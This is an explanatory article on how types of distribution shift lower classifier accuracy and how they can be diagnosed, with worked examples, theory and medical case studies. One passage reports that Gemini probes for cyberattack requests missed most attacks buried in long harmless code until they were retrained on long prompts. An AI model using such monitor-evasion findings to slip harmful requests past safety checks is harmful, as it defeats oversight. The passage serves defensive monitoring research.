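# How covariate, target, conditional and subpopulation shift degrade classifiers, and how reweighting and mapping methods try to correct them

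## What a classifier learns from its data, and four ways the data can change

Distribution shift, often called dataset shift, is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data people later use it on. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A training algorithm takes inputs whose correct class is already known and adjusts the classifier until it gets most of them right. Its accuracy on new inputs then depends on how closely they resemble the training inputs. If a hospital adopts a classifier trained at another hospital, accuracy can fall because the new hospital's patients are older, the disease is rarer there or the rules for diagnosis are stricter. Each of these changes calls for a different remedy, so researchers sort them into types, including covariate shift, target shift, conditional shift and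 subpopulation shift.

### Inputs, labels and the best possible classifier

A classifier should return the correct label y for an input x. In the running example of *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019), x is a patient's age and cholesterol level, and y is whether the patient develops heart disease. The labelled records come from a hospital in Budapest, but the classifier will be used at a hospital in Long Beach, California. Each hospital has its own joint distribution P(x,y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. The source distribution, here Budapest's, supplies the labelled training data, and the target distribution, here Long Beach's, is the one on which the classifier will be used. Long Beach can supply ages and cholesterol levels immediately, but the outcomes take years to observe. Unsupervised domain adaptation is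 the problem of adapting a classifier using labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, or risk, of a classifier h is its average loss over the whole distribution:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

With the 0/1 loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer. P(x,y) is unknown, so ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

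If we knew the distribution, the best classifier would return, for each input x, the class with the highest P(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. This Bayes-optimal classifier still makes mistakes. If 30% of patients with a certain age and cholesterol level develop heart disease, the best a classifier using only age and cholesterol can do is predict "healthy" for all of them, which is wrong for 30%.

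### Which part of the distribution changes

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

In the first split, P(x) describes which kinds of patients are seen, and P(y|x) gives the risk of disease for each kind. In the second, P(y) is the share of patients who are sick, and P(x|y) describes what sick and healthy patients look like. Both products give the same joint distribution, but each makes different changes easy to describe.

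In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) The Budapest and Long Beach patients differ in age. If a 60-year-old with a given cholesterol level runs the same risk in both cities, the age difference is a covariate shift.

In target shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose Long Beach is a referral centre where half of the patients have heart disease, compared with one in five in Budapest. The features of sick patients follow the same distribution in both places, and so do those of healthy patients.

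In conditional shift, either P(y|x) or P(x|y) changes. If doctors in Long Beach diagnose heart disease at an earlier stage than doctors in Budapest, they count some patients as sick who would count as healthy in Budapest, so P(y|x) changes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) calls this annotation shift and lists different grading scales and less experienced annotators as typical causes. Doctors in Long Beach may also prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to most of their heart patients. Those patients then have lower cholesterol readings than heart patients in Budapest, so P(x|y) changes.

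In subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups, and the groups' shares change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the source as Σ α(g) P(x,y|g) and the target as Σ β(g) P(x,y|g), where α(g) and β(g) are the shares of group g. For example, if men are three quarters of the patients in Budapest and one quarter in Long Beach, but P(x,y|g) is the same in both cities for men and for women, only the shares differ. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, add that every group in the target must also occur in the source. When the target consists of groups that the source lacks, they call the problem domain generalisation. In one of their tests of this kind, a classifier is trained to find tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from a hospital it has never seen. The two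 problems are not sharply separated, because a group can be present in the source but very rare.

Some benchmarks have a different fourth type. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, a comparison of adaptation methods, list subspace shift alongside covariate, target and conditional shift. Here the source and target distributions of x differ, but some function φ of the inputs keeps both its distribution and its relation to the label:

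Pₛ(φ(x)) = Pₜ(φ(x)) and Pₛ(y|φ(x)) = Pₜ(y|φ(x))

where s stands for source and t for target. Suppose that the two hospitals have patients of the same ages, with the same risk at each age, but that the Long Beach laboratory uses a cholesterol test that reads too high. Then φ(x) can simply be age. A classifier that uses age alone does equally well in both cities, although it gives up the information in the cholesterol reading. In a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement, subpopulation shift changes how many rows of each kind there are, while subspace shift spoils some columns and spares others.

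| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y∣x) | population drift, population shift |
| Target shift | P(y) | P(x∣y) | label shift, prior shift, prior probability shift, prevalence shift |
| Conditional shift | P(y∣x) or P(x∣y) | in stricter definitions, P(x) or P(y) respectively | concept shift, concept drift, annotation shift, manifestation shift |
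| Subpopulation shift | the groups' shares | the distribution inside each group | |
| Subspace shift | the distribution of x as a whole | the distribution of φ(x), and P(y∣φ(x)) | |

### Confusing names

In machine learning, "target" can mean either the distribution on which people use the classifier or the variable that the classifier predicts. "Target shift" uses the second meaning. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists other names for the same shift, including "class-prior change", "global drift" and "label shift". The "prior" in "class-prior change" is P(y), the probability of a class before anyone looks at the input.

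Conflicting definitions of a term do more harm than synonyms. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terminology in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found one published definition of covariate shift in which P(y|x) changes, although the usual definition holds it fixed. Their own formal definition of prior probability shift holds P(x|y) fixed, as above, but their concluding summary mistakenly holds P(y|x) fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) makes the same mistake in defining label shift, and Lalou and colleagues don't state which conditional they mean.

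Suppose that, at both hospitals, 60% of the sick and 30% of the healthy have high cholesterol. In Budapest, where one patient in five is sick, the sick with high cholesterol are 12% of all patients and the healthy with high cholesterol are 24%, so a patient with high cholesterol has a one in three chance of being sick. In Long Beach, where half of the patients are sick, the figures are 30% and 15%, and the chance is two in three. P(x|y) is the same at both hospitals, but P(y|x) for this patient is twice as high in Long Beach, so the Bayes-optimal answer switches from "healthy" to "sick". The mistaken definition holds P(y|x) fixed instead. Because the class proportions are the average of P(y|x) over the inputs, P(y) can then change only when P(x) does. That is a covariate shift which happens to alter the class balance, and a correction that relies on a stable P(x|y) would generally be the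 wrong one.

The terms "concept shift" and "conditional shift" overlap, and papers define them differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same, or a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays the same. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for examining shifts in health data, limits concept shift to a change in P(y|x), as when a new treatment alters the course of a disease. Lalou and colleagues use "conditional shift" for a change in either conditional. Castro and colleagues use it for changes in how a disease shows itself in the body, which are changes in P(x|y), and reserve "concept shift" for changes in P(y|x). Because the name alone doesn't identify which conditional has changed, a careful writer states it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when both factors of a split, such as P(x)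 and P(y|x), change at once with no restriction on how.

### How the types overlap

Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), relates the four quantities, so one rarely changes alone. A single change can also meet the definitions of two types of shift. González and colleagues construct a case in which the inputs of the two classes lie in separate intervals, so x determines the label whatever the class proportions are. A change in P(y) is then a target shift, because P(x|y) stays the same, and also a covariate shift, because P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Age and cholesterol do not separate the sick from the healthy so cleanly, and in most medical problems a target shift is not also a covariate shift.

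Subpopulation shift overlaps most with the others, because the definition does not restrict what the groups are. If the groups are the classes themselves, a change in their shares is exactly a target shift. For other groups, it helps to write the probability of the label as an average:

P(y|x) = Σ P(g|x) P(y|x,g)

If x reveals the group, for example because the records include the patient's sex, then P(g|x) is 1 for one group and 0 for the rest, even when the groups' shares change. If the risk within each group also stays the same, so does P(y|x), and the result is a covariate shift.

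Now suppose that the records leave out sex, and that among patients of a given age and cholesterol level, 40% of the men and 20% of the women develop heart disease. If three quarters of these patients are men, the overall risk is 35%. If one quarter are men, it is 25%. P(y|x) therefore changes for the classifier even though the risk within each sex stays the same. P(y|x) can also change when the label is part of the group's definition, as in "sick women". Recording sex does not help in that case, because the risk for women rises when sick women become a larger share of all women. Yang and colleagues note that most earlier work defined groups partly by the label, and they divide subpopulation shift into four finer types.

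The type of shift sometimes depends only on how finely the classes are divided. Ecologists who count plankton from photographs often merge many species into a few broad classes. González and colleagues consider what happens when one species multiplies. Its broad class becomes more common and the typical appearance of that class changes, so both P(y) and P(x|y) change. If the ecologists had labelled each species separately, the same event would have been only a target shift.

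Changes of equipment are harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts differences between scanners and between patient populations as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues treat an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, and separate changes in the anatomy (population shift) from changes in the measurement (acquisition shift). This matters because covariate shift requires P(y|x) to stay the same, and a new instrument can change it. If the Long Beach laboratory reads 240 where Budapest would read 210, the same x indicates a healthier patient in Long Beach, so P(y|x) differs between the cities. Real data may also combine several changes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) has a separate category for mixed shifts, in which the class proportions and the character of the images change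 together.

### What the direction of causation suggests

Without labels from the target, we can't observe P(y|x) or P(x|y) there, so the choice between covariate and target shift depends partly on background knowledge. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argued that the most useful knowledge is which variable causes the other. Prediction is causal when x causes y and anticausal when y causes x. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the digit a person intends to write (y) causes the marks on the paper (x).

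Their argument assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how the causes are distributed. P(effect|cause) then contains no information about P(cause), and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is the splicing of genetic sequences, where the sequences differ between species but the basic machinery that cuts and joins them may be the same. In a causal problem the mechanism is P(y|x), so a change in the inputs should produce covariate shift. In an anticausal problem the mechanism is P(x|y), so a change in the class proportions should produce target shift. The reverse conditional, P(cause|effect), depends on both the mechanism and the distribution of causes, so it can change when either does. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) concludes that covariate shift should hold only in the causal direction.

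Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only when x causes y, as in credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use prior probability shift only when y causes x, as in most medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms.

Medical problems are not always easy to classify as causal or anticausal. For images, Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not have changed the laboratory result from a biopsy, so predicting that result is anticausal. It might well have changed a dermatologist's diagnosis made from the photograph, so predicting that diagnosis is causal. The factor one should expect to be stable therefore differs between the two problems, even though the photographs are the same.

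Inputs can also include both causes and effects of the label. For heart disease, age is a cause and chest pain is an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) finds that covariate shift can still hold in such cases, provided that the move to the new setting does not act directly on the effects. A move to an older population can meet this condition, but a new way of recording chest pain violates it.

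All of this is a plausibility argument, and Schölkopf and colleagues say they prove no theorems. The way people collect data can also override the direction of causation. For example, doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. If they select on appearance alone, P(y|x) is the same among biopsied lesions as among all lesions, which gives covariate shift in an anticausal problem. The Long Beach referral centre has target shift in a largely causal problem. Age and cholesterol help cause heart disease, but a hospital that admits patients because they are sick changes P(y) and leaves P(x|y) unchanged.

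## How each shift lowers accuracy

A classifier can lose accuracy on the target data because its rule is no longer the best one available, or because the target data are harder to classify with any rule. Adaptation can repair only the first kind of loss, so it helps to measure the two separately.

### Accuracy drop and regret

The accuracy drop is the source accuracy minus the target accuracy. Regret compares the classifier with its rivals on the target. It is the classifier's target error minus the lowest target error that its model class can reach:

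regret(h) = Rₜ(h) − min Rₜ(h′)

Here Rₜ is the target risk under the 0/1 loss, and h′ ranges over the model class, the set of rules the training algorithm can choose from.

Suppose that age and cholesterol put every Budapest patient at either a 10% or a 90% risk of heart disease, and every Long Beach patient at either 30% or 70%. A classifier that predicts "sick" whenever the risk exceeds 50% is right for 90% of patients in Budapest and 70% in Long Beach. Its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower in Long Beach, but no other rule does better there, so its regret is zero.

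For a classifier that is the best in its class on the source, the two quantities are related as follows:

accuracy drop = regret + (lowest target error − lowest source error)

The bracketed term is the change in difficulty. It is negative when the target is easier than the source, and it can then fully offset the regret.

### Covariate shift

In a simple example, the three possible inputs A, B and C lie in that order on a line. A is common in the source and C in the target, while P(y|x) stays fixed.

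| Input | P(y=1∣x) | Source share | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the model class contains only single-threshold rules, which predict one class below a cut-off and the other class above it. The best such rule on the source predicts 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Its source accuracy is 0.5×0.9 + 0.4×0.8 + 0.1×0.2 = 0.79. On the target, the same rule scores 0.1×0.9 + 0.4×0.8 + 0.5×0.2 = 0.51, while the best threshold rule, which predicts 1 only for C, scores 0.73. Of the 28-point drop, 22 points are regret (0.73 − 0.51) and 6 are added difficulty (0.79 − 0.73).

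A rule that is free to choose for each input predicts 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. It scores 0.85 on the source and 0.81 on the target, and its regret is zero. Because P(y|x) does not change, the best answer for each input is the same in both places. The threshold rule fails because it cannot get both A and C right, so training sacrifices C, which is rare in the source. (Importance weights, which make the rare C examples count for more, would lead training to the 0.73 rule.)

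A flexible model can still fail where it has little or no training data. If the source sample contains three examples of C, a majority vote among them is wrong about 10% of the time, and when it is wrong, target accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.51. If C lies outside the support of the source, the data provide no information about it, and the prediction depends on how the model extrapolates.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested small classifiers, called probes, that use a language model's internal activations to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. One type, the attention probe, was trained on short prompts and missed 10% of attacks in short prompts. It missed 88% when the attack was surrounded by long stretches of harmless code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The surrounding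 code does not make the request harmless, so the correct label stays the same. The probe fails because it averages its evidence over all the tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage.

When the researchers included long prompts in the training data, the same type of probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but it also began to flag 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Almost all of the first probe's misses were therefore avoidable. Both probes were candidates in a study whose findings informed the probes Google later deployed.

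### Target shift

Let x be a single number, such as a test score. In class 0 it follows the normal distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in class 1 it follows N(2,1). If the classes are equally common, the best rule predicts class 1 whenever x exceeds 1, halfway between the means. This rule correctly classifies 84.1% of each class.

If class 1 falls from 50% to 10% of the data, accuracy stays at 0.841 because the rule is equally accurate on both classes. Among 1,000 people, the rule now flags 84 of the 100 in class 1 and 143 of the 900 in class 0, so precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls from 0.84 to 0.37.

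The best threshold is now the point where 10% of the class 1 density equals 90% of the class 0 density, which is 1 + ln(9)/2 = 2.10. It gives an accuracy of 0.930. The old threshold therefore has a regret of almost 9 points even though its accuracy has not dropped, because the shift has made the problem easier.

Accuracy falls when the shift runs in the opposite direction. A classifier trained with class 1 at 10% and a threshold of 2.10 scores 0.930 on its source. If class 1 rises to 50%, the classifier scores 0.721, while the best rule for the new data scores 0.841. Of the 21-point drop, 12 points are regret and 9 are added difficulty. Prior adjustment would remove the regret by moving the threshold.

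Accuracy may be the wrong goal when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. When class 1 makes up 10% of cases, the classifier detects only 46% of class 1 at the more accurate threshold of 2.10, compared with 84% at the old one. A hospital that wants to miss few sick patients might reasonably keep the old threshold and accept the false alarms.

Such false alarms are common in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes an approved detector of blood clots in the lungs that finds 94% of the clots and correctly clears 95% of scans without clots. At a hospital where 3% of scans contain a clot, 63% of its alarms are false. If half of the scans contained a clot and the detector's rates stayed the same, about 5% of its alarms would be false.

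Content moderation has the same problem, and positives are even rarer. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected random samples of tweets from one day in September 2022, of which 0.7% on average were hate speech. They measured average precision, which is a detector's precision averaged over the range of possible thresholds. On English text, the widely used Perspective API scored 58.9% on academic datasets and 10.1% on the random tweets.

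The change in class balance alone explains part of this fall. A detector that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hate speech, so the score tends to fall with that share even if the detector separates the classes equally well. The hateful tweets also attacked different groups from those that academic datasets emphasise, and nearly a third of the tweets that the best detectors ranked highest were offensive but not hateful. P(x|y) had therefore probably changed as well as P(y).

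### Conditional shift

When P(y|x) changes, a correct rule can become wrong even though the inputs look the same. Suppose doctors in Budapest count 40% of patients with a certain age and cholesterol level as sick. The best prediction is "healthy", which is right for 60% of them. Doctors in Long Beach, who diagnose earlier, count 65% of such patients as sick, so "healthy" is right for only 35%. Accuracy is 25 points lower than in Budapest, and the regret is 30 points because predicting "sick" would be right for 65%. More records from Budapest would only strengthen the evidence for predicting "healthy".

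When P(x|y) changes, the size of the drop in accuracy does not reliably indicate how much a correction could recover. In the earlier example, the two classes are normally distributed with equal shares and the threshold is 1. If treatment lowers the mean of class 1 from 2 to 1, accuracy falls from 84.1% to 67.1%. The best threshold for the new data gives only 69.1%, so just 2 of the 17 points lost are regret. If a faulty instrument instead adds 1 to every reading, accuracy falls less, to 73.9%, but the whole drop is regret because a threshold of 2 restores the original 84.1%.

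### Subpopulation shift

Suppose a classifier is 97% accurate on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 50% accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94.7%. If the two groups become equally common, overall accuracy falls to 73.5%, although accuracy within each group is unchanged. The regret depends on why the classifier does badly on the smaller group. If that group's labels are as unpredictable as coin tosses, no rule can do better on it. If some rule in the model class reaches 97% on both groups, the regret is 23.5 points.

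Ordinary training often produces such gaps. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports them on several benchmarks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to predict whether a person has blond hair. The data contain very few blond men, so a classifier can do well by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair. Once this shortcut classifies most examples correctly, those examples contribute little to the loss, and training gets only a weak signal to improve on hair colour itself. With ERM, average accuracy was 92.4%, while accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst (worst-group accuracy) was 50.5%. The figures were 88.8% and 32.2% on Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and 90.6% and 53.3% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

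Li and colleagues also trained generative classifiers on Waterbirds. These classifiers learn P(x|y) and then apply Bayes' rule, and they reached 79.4% accuracy on the worst group. The photographs are therefore not that hard, and they clearly contain information that the ordinary classifier did not use. The difference in accuracy is not strictly regret, because the generative classifiers belong to a different model class.

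A classifier can also be tested on a group that is missing from its training data. On the tissue slides from WILDS, ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals but 78.3% on slides from a new hospital, possibly because hospitals collect and stain their samples differently. If these differences leave some features unchanged, the shift resembles subspace shift, and a classifier loses accuracy to the extent that it relies on the features that do change.

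### A bound on target error

With full knowledge of both distributions, all of these losses are easy to calculate. In practice the target labels are missing. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error of a two-class classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in the model class satisfies

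Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

The first term, Rₛ(h), is the source error, which labelled source data can estimate.

The second term contains d̂, the divergence between an unlabelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample. Any two classifiers from the model class disagree on some fraction of each sample, and d̂ is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. One can approximate d̂ by labelling the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1 and training a classifier to tell them apart. The better this classifier separates them, the larger the divergence.

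The third term accounts for the limited sample size. Each sample contains m′ inputs, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the model class is. For rules that split a plot of age against cholesterol with a straight line, d is 3. With 10,000 patients from each hospital and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.32.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier in the model class can reach:

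λ = min [Rₛ(h′) + Rₜ(h′)]

This term is large when no classifier works well on both the source and the target. Estimating it requires target labels because it includes the target error. Unlabelled data cannot replace those labels. If every target label were swapped, the first three terms would stay the same, since none of them uses a target label, but a classifier with a target error of 10% would now have one of 90%. Only a further assumption, such as covariate shift with overlapping support, can connect the source labels to the target.

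The bound also has separate terms for two kinds of failure. If P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes, the true divergence is zero and λ accounts for the loss of accuracy. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as a measure of capacity to adapt. It adds that making the two samples look alike is not enough when no classifier does well on both. According to *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021), most feature-alignment methods ignore λ.

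The bound is a very loose forecast of accuracy. For the threshold rule in the three-input example, the source error is 0.21, half the divergence is 0.40 and λ is 0.70. These add up to 1.31 even without the sampling term, but an error rate cannot exceed 1 and the true target error is 0.49. For the unrestricted rule, the sum is 0.89 and the true error is 0.19. Its λ is still 0.34, because λ includes the unavoidable mistakes in both places. A small λ does not guarantee a useful bound either. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* shows that when λ is zero, an intermediate step of the proof reduces to the statement that the target error is at most the source error plus the difference between the two, which is true of any two numbers.

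### Class proportions and noise in a controlled experiment

In *Beyond the Loss Curve* (February 2026), Khorasani, Chen and colleagues varied two kinds of shift separately in a setting where the best possible accuracy is known. They trained generative models called normalizing flows on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then used the generated images, rather than the photographs, as their data. The flows give the exact P(x|y) for these images, so Bayes' rule gives the exact P(y|x), and the best possible accuracy is 99.77%.

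The researchers altered only the training images and always tested on the same clean images. Accuracy was 97.7% when the classes had equal shares of the training set and 97.4% when their shares were 70%, 20% and 10%. The researchers also added random noise to the training images, whose pixel values run from −1 to 1. Accuracy was 97.6% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 95.7% at 0.10 and 76.9% at 0.15. The last figure is imprecise because it is the average of only three runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

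The clean test images had not become harder to classify, so nearly all of the accuracy loss from noise was avoidable. The loss did not show up in the source data, where accuracy on held-out noisy images was still 98.0% at the highest noise level.

Class proportions mattered so little because the three classes hardly overlap. If the evidence in an image favours "cat" over "dog" by thousands to one, a sevenfold change in the prior odds does not alter the prediction. In the two-Gaussian example, many inputs are ambiguous, so their classification depends on the class balance.

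Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters more than its size, which goes beyond their evidence. They call the added noise covariate shift, but it is not a pure case. It changes P(x|y) for every class and can also change P(y|x), because a noisy image that looks like a cat may have started as a dog. In the main text, they also describe the noise as comparable in size to the class imbalance, based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. But according to the appendix, they calculated this divergence from the class shares alone, so it is almost zero for noise with balanced classes. The experiment shows that strong noise did more damage than strong imbalance, but it does not measure the two on a common scale.

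Class proportions seem to matter more in real tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared classifiers on 15 tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital. The accuracy of well-tuned standard models dropped by 1 to 34 points. Larger changes in class proportions tended to accompany larger drops, with a correlation of about 0.7. Outcomes like readmission are hard to predict from a patient's records, so the classes overlap and their proportions matter more. But the correlation is with accuracy drops, not regret, and some of the targets may simply have been harder. Gardner and colleagues also point out that almost all real shifts combine several types, so attributing a drop to one type takes further analysis.

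### Deployed medical classifiers

Some of the best-documented failures involve sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Evaluations usually report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent results from 11 sites and obtained 0.65. The individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

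A change in sepsis prevalence alone cannot explain this. AUROC compares pairs of patients, one from each class, so it stays the same when P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Either the model's inputs differed within each class, or the hospitals' evaluators defined sepsis differently from Epic, which is a change in P(y|x).

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. It beat the original in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Much of the original's weakness was therefore not due to unusually difficult patients.

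The scores still were not comparable across locations. The table gives the score threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and its precision at that threshold.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% of cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.13 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.26 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.25 |
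| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.20 |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with local thresholds, about three quarters or more of the flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis.

A classifier can also deteriorate without moving to a new hospital. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months with their models and thresholds unchanged. Their AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.07 from validation to the later period of use. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, deteriorated sooner. In the first six months, the AUROC of a system that predicts transfers to intensive care fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later reached 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks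 are too extreme. For some of the systems, the outcomes needed to measure these changes did not arrive until weeks after the predictions.

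## Finding out which shift has occurred

Target labels often arrive late, so diagnosis usually starts with unlabelled target data. These data can show that P(x) has changed and for which inputs. Finding out whether P(y|x) has changed requires target labels.

### Tests on unlabelled data

The most general test uses a classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs, the same kind that approximates the divergence in the bound on target error. An analyst trains it on part of a pool with equal numbers of each and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P(x) is the same for source and target, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 55% is strong evidence of a shift. In the three-input example, where A falls from 50% to 10% of the data and C rises from 10% to 50%, the best possible classifier of this kind is right 70%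 of the time.

When a classifier is trained to tell two datasets apart, the variables it relies on show where the shift lies. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compared census records of people aged 25 or under with records of the general population. Age was the most important variable for telling them apart, as expected from how the groups were chosen.

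This test can reach high accuracy even when the shift is harmless. If Budapest records height in centimetres and Long Beach in inches, the test separates the hospitals perfectly, but a heart disease classifier that ignores height loses no accuracy. Accuracy near 50% does not rule out a shift, because the samples may be too small to reveal it.

Comparing predicted classes takes less work, because it needs only the existing classifier. In the example with two normal distributions, the classes are equally common in the source, and a threshold of 1 assigns 50% of it to class 1. If class 1 falls to 10% in the target and P(x|y) stays the same, the threshold assigns 23% of the target to class 1. Such a fall suggests target shift, but covariate shift can also produce it. Across the tasks in TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found that changes in a model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with changes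 in P(x), although they call the finding exploratory.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out target shift. Under target shift, P(x|y) stays the same, so the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes in new proportions. If the source classes are N(0,1) and N(2,1), for example, no mixture of them would produce many inputs around 6. When a mixture does fit, its proportions estimate the new class balance, which corrections for target shift use. Unlabelled inputs can't rule out covariate shift, because it allows any P(x).

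The last step is to look for target inputs outside the source support. The source-against-target classifier can help find them, because it gives such inputs a probability near 1 of coming from the target. Checking the range of each variable separately can miss them, since the Budapest data may include 80-year-olds and patients with a cholesterol reading of 300, but no 80-year-old with that reading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that methods for making the source and target inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information.

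### What unlabelled data cannot show

An example adapted from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows why these tests miss changes in P(y|x). In it, x is a number between 0 and 1, and the model class contains only rules that predict class 1 below a cut-off and class 0 above it. The source inputs are spread evenly over the range. Their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1.

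Suppose the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data follow the same distributions in two worlds, A and B. In world A, every target label is 1, and the same inputs also have label 1 in the source, so this is a covariate shift. In world B, every target label is 0, so P(y|x) has changed. Any test that uses only these data gives the same results in both worlds.

The correction also has to be chosen without knowing which shift has occurred. The best rule on the source has its cut-off at 0.7, but reweighting gives more weight to the source examples above 0.9 and leads to a rule that predicts 1 everywhere.

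| Training method | Target error in world A | Target error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighting | 0% | 100% |

An analyst could exclude world B by assuming covariate shift, but that would not guarantee successful adaptation. Ben-David and colleagues proved that adaptation can still fail if only one of two quantities from the previous section's bound on target error is small. These quantities are the divergence between the source and target inputs, and λ, the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier can reach. For any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, they could construct a problem that has covariate shift and one small quantity, but in which the algorithm's target error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

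To prove this for a small λ, they alter the example so that source and target inputs interleave between 0.9 and 1 without ever coinciding. No input there has a label from both distributions, so both worlds are consistent with covariate shift. λ is also small in both, because predicting 1 everywhere gives a source error of 0.2 and no target error in world A, and the cut-off at 0.7 gives a source error of 0.1 and no target error in world B. Narrower bands make λ as small as one likes. But any prediction for a target input is wrong in exactly one of the worlds, so an algorithm's target errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

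The construction for a small divergence alternates source and target inputs over the whole range and gives every source input the label 0. Any interval contains almost the same share of the source as of the target, so the divergence is tiny. The target labels could still be all 0 or all 1, and the algorithm cannot determine which.

If both the divergence and λ are small, ordinary training succeeds whether or not there is covariate shift. But checking λ requires target labels.

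Ben-David and colleagues argue that the results still hold if every input has a tiny probability in both distributions, so they don't depend on constructions that seem contrived, such as a hospital that treats only patients with odd ages. They add that when possible inputs far outnumber the examples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples. Assuming covariate shift then constrains very little unless one also assumes, for example, that similar patients have similar risks.

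Further assumptions do not always make the problem easy. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also identified settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which proves that such data can help.

### Splitting the loss with some target labels

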